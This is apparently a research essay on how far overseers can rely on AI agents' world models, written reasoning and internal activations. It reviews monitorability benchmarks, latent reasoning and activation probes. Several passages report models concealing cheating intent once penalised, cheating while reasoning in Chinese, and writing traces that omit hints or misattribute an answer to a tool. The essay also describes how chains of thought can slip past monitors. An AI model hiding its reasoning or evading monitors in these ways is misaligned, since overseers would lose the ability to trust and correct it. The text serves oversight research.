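Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. An explanation written in that interval may describe a decision the model has already made. The earlier text still affects the choice, which changed when they gave the model reasoning from a different decision.

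The second version of Tycho has one safeguard, also optional, that lets the program affect play. Like Rodionov's plan executor, it can stop a planned series of moves as soon as the screen differs from the model's prediction. The overseer then knows that the program determined whether the later moves went ahead, even if the program doesn't explain why the actor chose them.

### Capable agents that leave no model

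For the updated study, Lehmann and colleagues ran four newer models three times under each policy. The agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games, and every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.68 RHAE. The policies no longer differ much in score, so the table compares the share of moves that matched a plan from the planner and the average cost of playing all 25 games.

| Model | No model | Own model | Model on request | Automatic repair |
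|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | –, $26 | 34%, $35 | 40%, $91 | 58%, $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | –, $49 | 4%, $62 | 46%, $161 | 79%, $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | –, $142 | almost none, $146 | almost none, $134 | 42%, $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | –, $164 | almost none, $158 | almost none, $160 | 65%, $449 |

The Claude models hardly ever built a world model when the software didn't build one for them. In the twelve runs where they had the choice, they called the builder once, received one plan and never used the editing tools on a model. They also wrote some search code of their own, which these counts don't include. The GPT models used the world model in every run, although GPT-6.2 Astra used it little when it had to write the model itself.

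Having a world model saved a small share of moves. The GPT models needed about 5% fewer moves with a world model on request than with none. Automatic repair saved 14% of moves for Claude Fable 5.2 and 6% for Claude Opus 5.5, at roughly three times the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol completed nearly every game without a world model for $26.

The models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, which may explain part of the difference between the families. But older models also differed by family. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 an optional simulator for games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were never wrong. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every case, GPT-5 in 21% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%.

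Access to the simulator lowered Llama-4-Maverick's success rate from 35% to 27% and barely changed GPT-5's (47% without it, 48% with it). Requiring all the models to use it worsened average results on every task. That problem may be disappearing, since automatic repair did not lower the average score of any of the four newer models in Tycho.

An overseer therefore can't assume that a capable agent will leave a program to inspect, and a missing program is not a sign that the agent is hiding something. Direct reasoning may be enough, much as a model may need its chain of thought only on harder tasks. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the public games, leaving them less to work out.

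An overseer can require a program, as automatic repair does, but the program will then describe the builder's understanding of the game, and the actor may be working from a different one. In 31–45% of the cases where an agent finished a level on a plan under automatic repair, the program had made a wrong prediction about the game along the way. The builder corrected the program, and the actor carried on with the same moves. The error may not have affected the route, or the actor may have had its own reasons for taking that route, and an overseer can't tell which from the corrected program.

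## How the choice of level changes written reasoning

When an agent leaves no program to inspect, its overseer has to rely on its written reasoning. How much the agent needs to write depends partly on how it represents the problem. A better representation might let it write less, which could make the writing either less informative to the overseer or easier to review.

### Why a better abstraction may expose less

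Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write down its reasoning when a task is hard enough. They trust this need more than a habit of writing, which a future model might override. They also think that many of the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself to another computer without anyone noticing, take enough planning that the model would have to write its reasoning down, but they leave open whether this is true of all serious harms.

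Whether a model has to write depends on how many steps must happen one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this idea into a quantity they could calculate. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as its chain of thought. In simplified form, a model has to write when

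*n* > *d*

where *n* is the number of steps the problem needs in sequence and *d* is the number the model can do internally.

The network's design limits *d*, but a change of abstraction lowers *n* without changing *d*. Suppose a model can do ten steps internally. Searching for a way to cover the cut chessboard with dominoes takes far more than ten, so much of the search has to appear in the trace. The colour argument takes about three: the missing corners share a colour, so the numbers of black and white squares are unequal, so no tiling exists. The model could do all of that internally and write only "No". It might still write out the argument from habit, but the overseer could no longer rely on it to do so.

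This argument is weaker if the model has to discover the abstraction during the task. It may take many steps to try coordinates, then stripes, then a chequered pattern, and some of those steps would appear in the trace. A model that was trained on the puzzle can skip them.

### Why fewer, larger steps may be easier to follow

The opposing argument is that a very long trace can be almost as unhelpful to an overseer as no trace at all. A person can check each of three steps properly but will skim a log of ten thousand, and will probably miss a mistake or a bad motive in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that a trace can't and shouldn't record every influence on an answer, since that would mean copying out the network's entire computation. They describe a monitorable trace as an "abstraction" that has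 to state the key factors.

Both arguments could be right, because one is about whether the model writes the information down and the other is about whether the reader finds it. Researchers could test which matters more by having the same model solve the same problems in two representations, at equal accuracy, with a planted influence such as a misleading hint. If exposure matters most, even a monitor with unlimited time should miss the hint more often when the model uses the higher-level representation. If readability matters most, a monitor with limited time should catch the hint more often in that representation. The main experiments so far have varied how long a model thinks, how large it is or how hard the problem is, so they provide only indirect evidence.

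### How OpenAI measured monitorability

The broadest of these experiments is *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan and colleagues that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. The researchers built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- **Intervention** evaluations change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer.
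- **Process** evaluations use tasks with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property** evaluations concern something that testers can establish about the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated. The monitor has to predict it from the agent's reasoning or actions.

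Process evaluations come closest to testing abstraction, because the monitor has to recognise a method.

The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its simplest form:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case catches 100% but clears none, so it scores 0.

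Intervention evaluations need a correction, because a model with a hint would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks answer B in 60% of attempts with the hint and in 15% without it. The share of B answers that the hint must have influenced is at least

*R* = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75

If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 60% of the B answers, its corrected true positive rate is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. Without the correction, the score would penalise the model for not mentioning a hint it may not have used.

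OpenAI found that models were generally more monitorable when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Most of the leading models tested were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

The researchers could also learn more by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly, so an overseer may be able to start with a short trace and ask for detail where it matters. The new reasoning the model wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the reply itself. OpenAI concludes that models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user.

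### The monitorability tax

Longer reasoning also tends to make a model more capable, so OpenAI compared models at equal capability. The researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute (the computation spent on the first and largest stage of training). They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models with the same average score on standard tests.

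A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was generally easier to monitor. This is expected under the necessity argument, because a larger network does more computation for each token it writes and so can do more of its reasoning in its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without writing it down.

The small model usually uses more computation in total, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units in total. The small model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 units in total. The tax is the extra 6,000 units. OpenAI also uses the term for lost capability, since a developer could have used the 16,000 units to generate 1,600 tokens with the large model and probably got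 slightly better answers. Neither definition includes the extra time the small model takes to finish.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax might be larger or smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

### Length and level of abstraction

These experiments measured the length of reasoning, not its level of abstraction, so they don't show that overseers should prefer detailed, low-level reasoning. A trace can grow because the model takes more steps in the same units, switches to finer units, or checks its answer a second time. Deleting every other line of the domino log would halve its length without making it more abstract. Adding examples could stretch the colour proof to a page, but it would still be about colours.

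Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how much depends on what a shorter trace leaves out. They trained three small open models to reason in fewer tokens, using three methods:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off any response that passes a fixed limit.
- **L1** states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
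- **GLP** rewards correct answers that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

In one test, each model helped a user with a decision after receiving evidence of the user's views. Traces became up to 70% shorter, but no model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08. Even the shortest traces opened with a description of the user, such as "Since Greg is left leaning". Stating the influence of the user's views takes one sentence, which fits in a short trace.

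In another test, medical questions came with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62 with L1's tightest target of 512 tokens. The losses were larger where training had shortened a model's traces more relative to their original length. Absolute length didn't explain the losses. Olmo3-7B with the same target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

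Some of Qwen3-8B's heavily compressed traces no longer mentioned the cue and gave clinical reasons for the same answer. Qwen3-4B's traces more often presented the cue as merely confirming a conclusion the model had reached by itself. "I chose C because colleagues favour it" would have been shorter than either kind of trace, and more useful. The traces could therefore have stated the cue's influence and still been short, but the training rewarded only correct answers and brevity.

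Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by asking whether a trace helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. Their score is

NSG = (*a*_cot − *a*_no) / (1 − *a*_no)

where *a*_cot and *a*_no are the predictor's accuracy with and without the trace. If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the score is 0.33. After training, the score was significantly lower in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method, mostly because the models had become less consistent.

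For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for 1% of the others. After L1 training with a medium target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor. This explanation was easy to read and at a sensible level of abstraction, but it had become a poor way to predict the model's answers.

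By contrast, GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily less informative. However, the study only covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and doesn't include long agent tasks, where there is far more for a trace to leave out.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

A trace can also use the right units and still get the steps wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by using a program to check every step. They trained small language models from scratch on problems and worked solutions from iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics problems.

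In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and so on. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. The trace should define the necessary quantities one at a time, each from earlier ones. To keep numbers small, arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

The generator records which quantities depend on which, so the checker can test whether each step reads the right inputs and calculates correctly, and whether the trace ends at the quantity in the question. If a step should use the number of salivary glands but uses the number of manatees, the trace is invalid, even if both numbers are 21 and the answer is correct.

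The researchers trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The table gives results for a model trained only on valid traces.

| Operations | Correct answer and valid trace (share of all problems) | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 7.5% | 83.3% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 31.6% | 58.0% |

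The columns fit together. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers have invalid traces, so the other 68.4% of correct answers make up 39.7% of all problems. Accuracy is therefore

0.397 / (1 − 0.316) = 0.580

In counts, the model answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems correctly, and 750 of those answers had invalid traces.

Of the 750, 352 would have been easy to spot because they strayed too far from the expected format for the program to read. Another 384 passed every check that needs only the trace and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong inputs. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error, so an overseer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

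These results complicate the necessity argument. A model trained to answer without any trace got 17.7% right at 23 operations, little better than the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero. Writing a trace clearly helped, even though much of what the model wrote was invalid. In another test, the researchers scrambled the tokens in about the first fifth of every training trace. The resulting model wrote similar jumbles and never produced a valid trace, but it scored 60.1%. Text can evidently help a model even when it isn't a derivation that anyone could follow.

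The models have only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to leading systems. They also didn't measure faithfulness, so an invalid trace might accurately reflect a muddled computation. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the training traces were perfect and the model had no incentive to hide anything. Validity still fell on problems harder than those in training. An overseer is most likely to need the trace on problems like these.

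### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

Most iGSM problems also contain facts irrelevant to the question, and the models nearly always ignored them. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, took this as evidence that models plan which quantities to compute. If so, the models would be selecting the relevant details, as a good abstraction requires.

Puduppully and colleagues suspected that the models had only copied the habit from their training traces, which never included anything unnecessary. They trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of the new model's traces had no unneeded quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The new model averaged about two and a half per trace.

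In training, the original model's questions had always been about the last quantity in the chain, which nothing else depended on. A model that just worked towards the end would have looked as if it were selecting what it needed. To test for this, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. In the manatee problem, the new question might be only about salivary glands, so the model should stop before it reaches the organs in a salt marsh.

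The models sometimes continued toward the old endpoint. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces contained an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities in the traces were on the way to the old endpoint, compared with only 18–28% of the unneeded quantities available, so the models had partly learned which endpoint questions usually ask for.

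Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a lean trace is not enough to show planning. But in their results the model stopped in the right place more than nine times in ten, so habit can't account for all of its behaviour. An overseer who sees a lean trace should still ask a different question about the same problem before concluding that the model knows what matters.

### When the writing is necessary but leaves out a key factor

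Researchers doubted that models' written reasoning was faithful before today's reasoning models existed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues separately found that plausible explanations can omit factors that changed the answer, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues found the same in reasoning models. But Baker and colleagues reported that year that monitors reading models' reasoning reliably caught the models cheating on coding tasks.

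To explain the mixed results, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that the failures came from tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning, where the text may only justify an answer the network has already computed. They expected the text to be monitorable when the model needs it to do the task.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on problems that the model needed a chain of thought to solve. In one task, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's laboratory results, medical history and other details. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then removed one detail at a time and sampled many new chains of thought to see how often the answer changed.

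The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning traces almost never used either. These influences may be medically legitimate, but an overseer reading the traces wouldn't have known about them.

A model might need to write out one part of a task but handle another silently. For example, it could convert the laboratory values in writing, then take the patient's sex into account at the last moment. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the detail and added it only after the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from changing the course of the written reasoning, though it did not appear there.

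The researchers expect traces to become reliable when the specific factor a monitor is looking for takes many consecutive steps to work out. They haven't tested this, and their models had at most 31 billion parameters. If they are right, an overseer can't rely on a trace just because the task is hard. A long diagnosis can still include a consideration that the model reduces to a single feature, such as "female", which takes no steps to work out and so may never appear in the trace.

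### What reinforcement learning does to the text

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, which so far seems fairly harmless, though Korbak and colleagues worried that it could make reasoning less legible. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two large training runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that faithfulness also improved early in training and then levelled off.

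Rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good is riskier. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal.

Rewards for brevity have had less consistent effects. They push a model to write less but don't restrict what it writes, so the harm probably depends on whether the shorter text still has room for an honest account. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention a study by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but the models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Many human overseers could not follow that reasoning, though a monitor that reads Chinese still could.

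A model may also get better at evading monitors while its monitorability score stays the same. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text will struggle to hide anything in it. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase that control.

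Further training can reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. Three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through compression, all improved after this training. But a trace can carry a lot of information in units the overseer doesn't share, so rewarding informative text may not always produce text that people can follow.

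### Newer models need to write less

The latest evidence on leading models is mostly about what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues found that as pretraining makes models better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. They expect models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing.

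*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models can already do computation that affects their answers without leaving any interpretable sign of it in their output. In September, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra was reasoning less in visible text. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

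Results from smaller models are more encouraging on tasks that are still too long for them to do internally. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters by editing their written steps. The larger models followed the edits more consistently and almost never corrected them without saying so, so their answers depended more on the written steps. This dependence may therefore grow with capability until a model can do the whole task internally, and weaken after that.

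A model could stop needing to write because of a change in either *n* or *d*. Draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more steps internally. That would raise *d*. However, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of *d* has grown only slowly in recent years among models with publicly available weights.

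If unwritten reasoning improves faster than depth grows, these models may be using their layers more efficiently or recalling more from training. They may also have learned representations that let them solve the same problems in fewer steps, which would lower *n*. Only this last explanation would mean that better abstraction is reducing what overseers can see. Overseers can't determine which explanation is correct from the traces, because the models no longer write the relevant steps.

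## Abstractions held inside the network

Steps that a model doesn't write down happen inside the network, and researchers can look for them there. For each token, every layer computes an activation, a list that may contain several thousand numbers. The list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers compare two arrows by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

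Finding a pattern in the activations shows that some information is present, but the model may not be using it. Researchers test this with causal interventions, in which they change the activations and see how the output changes. In steering, a common type of intervention, they push an activation in a chosen direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this standard of evidence with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activated a feature associated with Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

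### When "attack" means "pick up"

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, used these methods to follow an abstraction as it formed. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks. There are four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the words. In one vocabulary the actions become attack, succumb, overcome and feast, and "block C is on block A" becomes "block C craves block A". A solution may begin like this:

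1. Feast block C from block A. (Unstack C from A.)
2. Succumb block C. (Put C down.)
3. Attack block A. (Pick A up.)
4. Overcome block A from block C. (Stack A on C.)

The prompt lists the conditions and effects of every action, so a solver can work out what "attack" does without knowing that it replaces "pick up". QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary wording and about a third with the substituted words, and its average trace grew from about 3,600 tokens to 16,200.

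Other vocabularies were easier or harder for QwQ, which solved 48% of puzzles with the verbs whisper, banish, entangle and unmask, but only 5% with plant, harvest, nurture and prune. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that related words are harder to detach from their usual meanings. QwQ solved 27% with a cooking vocabulary, which doesn't fit this explanation very well.

### Separating the action from the word

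The activation at "attack" reflects the English word, the puzzle, the position in the text and much else. To isolate the action, the researchers took averages in three stages, always within a single layer:

*r*(*a*, *N*, *T*) = average activation at mentions of action *a* in vocabulary *N*, near token *T*

*c*(*a*, *N*, *T*) = *r*(*a*, *N*, *T*) − average of *r*(*a*′, *N*, *T*) over all actions *a*′

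*m*(*a*, *T*) = average of *c*(*a*, *N*, *T*) over all vocabularies *N*

The subtraction removes whatever the action words in one vocabulary have in common. The final average should then cancel what is specific to each word and keep what "attack", "illuminate" and "whisper" share when they all mean "pick up". Here is an invented example with two actions, where each activation is only two numbers.

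| Words for pick up and put down | Pick up, *r* | Put down, *r* | Average | Pick up, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack, succumb | (9, 3) | (7, 1) | (8, 2) | (1, 1) |
| illuminate, silence | (2, 9) | (0, 5) | (1, 7) | (1, 2) |

The two original arrows for "pick up" have a cosine similarity of 0.51, and the two centred ones have a similarity of 0.95. Their average, *m*, is (1, 1.5).

In QwQ, the vectors representing the same action in different vocabularies became more similar as the reasoning went on, until the similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens. Around then, the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. The comparison covers 14 of the study's 15 main vocabularies and excludes the one in which the model recognised the puzzle.

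Each action also grew less similar to the shared arrows for the other actions. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning to tell the actions apart, but much of the drop occurs because the centred arrows add up to zero. An arrow that moves towards its own action's average therefore has to move away from the others taken together.

### Does the new meaning affect the answer?

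If the late arrows contain a better understanding of the puzzle, supplying them early should help. The researchers took arrows from the 7,000-token point of 40 solved puzzles and mixed them into the action and state words between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of 100 other puzzles:

*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

Here *h* is the original activation and *v* is the late arrow. They then rescaled *h*′ to the length of *h*, so only its direction changed. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the 14 vocabularies.

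| Layer | Arrows from the same vocabulary | Arrows averaged across vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

These effects are small. The "attack" vocabulary gained 11 points at its best layer, but others gained almost nothing. Both results at layer 20 and the cross-vocabulary result at layer 40 are significant at the 5% level, but none would remain so after a standard correction for running eight tests.

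As a control, random arrows of the same length were tested. They lowered accuracy slightly at layer 20 but raised it in the earliest layers, perhaps by disrupting the misleading English meanings. In a smaller test, the researchers shuffled the arrows, so that "pick up" might receive the arrow for "stack". Shuffling hurt performance between about layers 5 and 20, as expected if the arrows carry the meanings of particular actions. But from layer 30 onwards, shuffled arrows helped about as much as correct ones, so the gains there may not depend on giving each word the right meaning.

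Removing the arrows produced somewhat firmer evidence. Subtracting each action's own arrow lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of 1.06. When the researchers instead overwrote the action words with the shared arrows, accuracy was again higher with the correct assignments than with shuffled ones. But the model stayed reasonably accurate even when every action received the same arrow, so much of the information it used must have come from the surrounding text.

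### What a reader of the trace would see

The model represents "attack" differently at token 7,000 than it did near the start of the trace, but an overseer who reads "attack block A" in both places sees the same word. A monitor that scans for alarming words would flag both uses. Representations also change in ordinary Blocksworld, where nothing is disguised. Early in those traces, the activations for "pick up" have almost no similarity to the shared arrow from the mystery puzzles, but they move towards it as the model reasons. An overseer therefore can't assume that a word has kept its familiar meaning, or that a definition near the top of a long trace still holds at the end.

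The model might state the change in its text, with a line such as "so attack lifts a block off the table". Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They print no traces and describe them only in general terms: the model compares the start with the goal, works backwards, tries out actions, then builds a plan and verifies it. A model could do all that without writing a definition, just as a child can use "under" correctly without being able to define it.

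Their comparison with QwQ's base model, the model before its training in long reasoning, partly answers this question. When the base model read QwQ's traces, its activations shifted in much the same way, though a little more slowly. The prompt and trace therefore contain enough information for a second network to derive the new meanings, whether or not a person could find them stated there. The result also suggests that the base model already had this ability, and that training in reasoning taught QwQ to write the long text in which the ability becomes useful.

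In the excluded vocabulary the actions were random strings such as "tltezi" and "jchntg". QwQ recognised Blocksworld, wrote down which string stood for which action, and solved 65% of the puzzles. Its traces shrank from the usual 15,000–20,000 tokens to about 2,000. The researchers suspect that the training data included some version of this puzzle. The lack of misleading meanings can't fully explain the success, because QwQ solved only 29% when the actions had pronounceable nonsense names such as "flixate" and "grample".

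The short trace is much easier to check, since an overseer can compare its four translations with the rules in the prompt. But it records recognition and leaves out how the model would discover what the actions do. If someone had quietly changed one rule, a model that relied on recognition might have applied the old rule, much as older models played unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games as if they were Tetris or Breakout.

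### Networks that never state a rule

QwQ at least writes while its representations change. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC competition, solves puzzles without any text. It has 7 million parameters, compared with QwQ's 32 billion, and *ARC Prize 2025* reports scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It works like this:

1. Start with the puzzle *x*, a first answer *y* and a set of working numbers *z*.
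2. Update *z* several times, using *x*, *y* and the current *z*.
3. Update *y*, using the new *z*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to 16 rounds.

The numbers in *z* do the job that a chain of thought does in a language model. An overseer could see which cells of the answer changed after each round, but would find no rule that explains why. It isn't clear from the scores that there is a general rule. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) asks whether the model reasons in a way that generalises or relies on regularities of the dataset and extra computation at test time. If the rule were written out, a person could begin to answer that question by reading it.

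### Language models that reason in activations

Some language models now work in a similar way. Normally a model turns its activation into a token and reads that token back in at the next step, which discards most of what the activation contained. A latent reasoning model feeds the activation itself back in. In the notation of *Ulterior Motives* (2026), written reasoning goes

*x* → *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ → *a*

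and latent reasoning goes

*x* → *z*₁, …, *z*_L → *a*

where *x* is the question, each *r* a token, each *z* an activation and *a* the answer. One such model, Coconut, starts with written solutions, and its training then replaces the written steps with latent ones until none remain, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes.

The attraction is efficiency. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Latent Space*, argue that most tokens in written reasoning keep the text grammatical and coherent and add little substance. For an overseer the cost is obvious, because Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring rests on long reasoning having to pass through text. After September's reports about Astra's architecture, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according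 to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

The loss may be smaller than it looks for an overseer with access to the activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to reason in text, in activations or not at all. They added hints that gave away the correct answer and asked monitors to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer.

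In mathematics, the model's written reasoning often revealed the hint's influence. For example, the model might calculate 50 and then answer 60. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of the others. For questions about everyday knowledge, the figures were 26% and 7%, because it is easy to write a plausible reason for almost any answer. On these questions, a monitor that read the reasoning did no better than one that saw only the answer.

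The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The table shows its scores on new datasets. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the probe always ranked hint-driven answers above the others. CODI and SIM-CoT are two methods of latent reasoning.

| Reasoning | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
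| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Latent reasoning made oversight only slightly harder in mathematics, but with SIM-CoT the probe performed close to chance on the everyday questions. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, and it returns only a score. An overseer can learn from the score that a hint mattered, but not what rule the model followed.

Several groups have tried to translate latent steps back into text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map reconstructs written reasoning steps with high fidelity. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), a decoder recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half the questions. When the researchers edited a question to change one intermediate value, the decoded steps usually contained the new value.

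Decoded steps can still mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared latent reasoning models with matched controls and found that patterns others had attributed to latent reasoning also appeared in models without the latent loop, and even in untrained models. A decoded pattern therefore needs to be checked against controls before it counts as evidence of latent reasoning.

### Describing activations in words

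A probe answers one question that somebody thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool at Anthropic that describes an activation without being given a question. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description in English.
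2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the FVE is 0.7. The tools for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

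This reward doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty kept it close to that style. Some early runs without this preparation produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The descriptions revealed steps that the models hadn't written down. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a reader of the trace would have thought the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself, and a separate method that traces influence through the network supported this.

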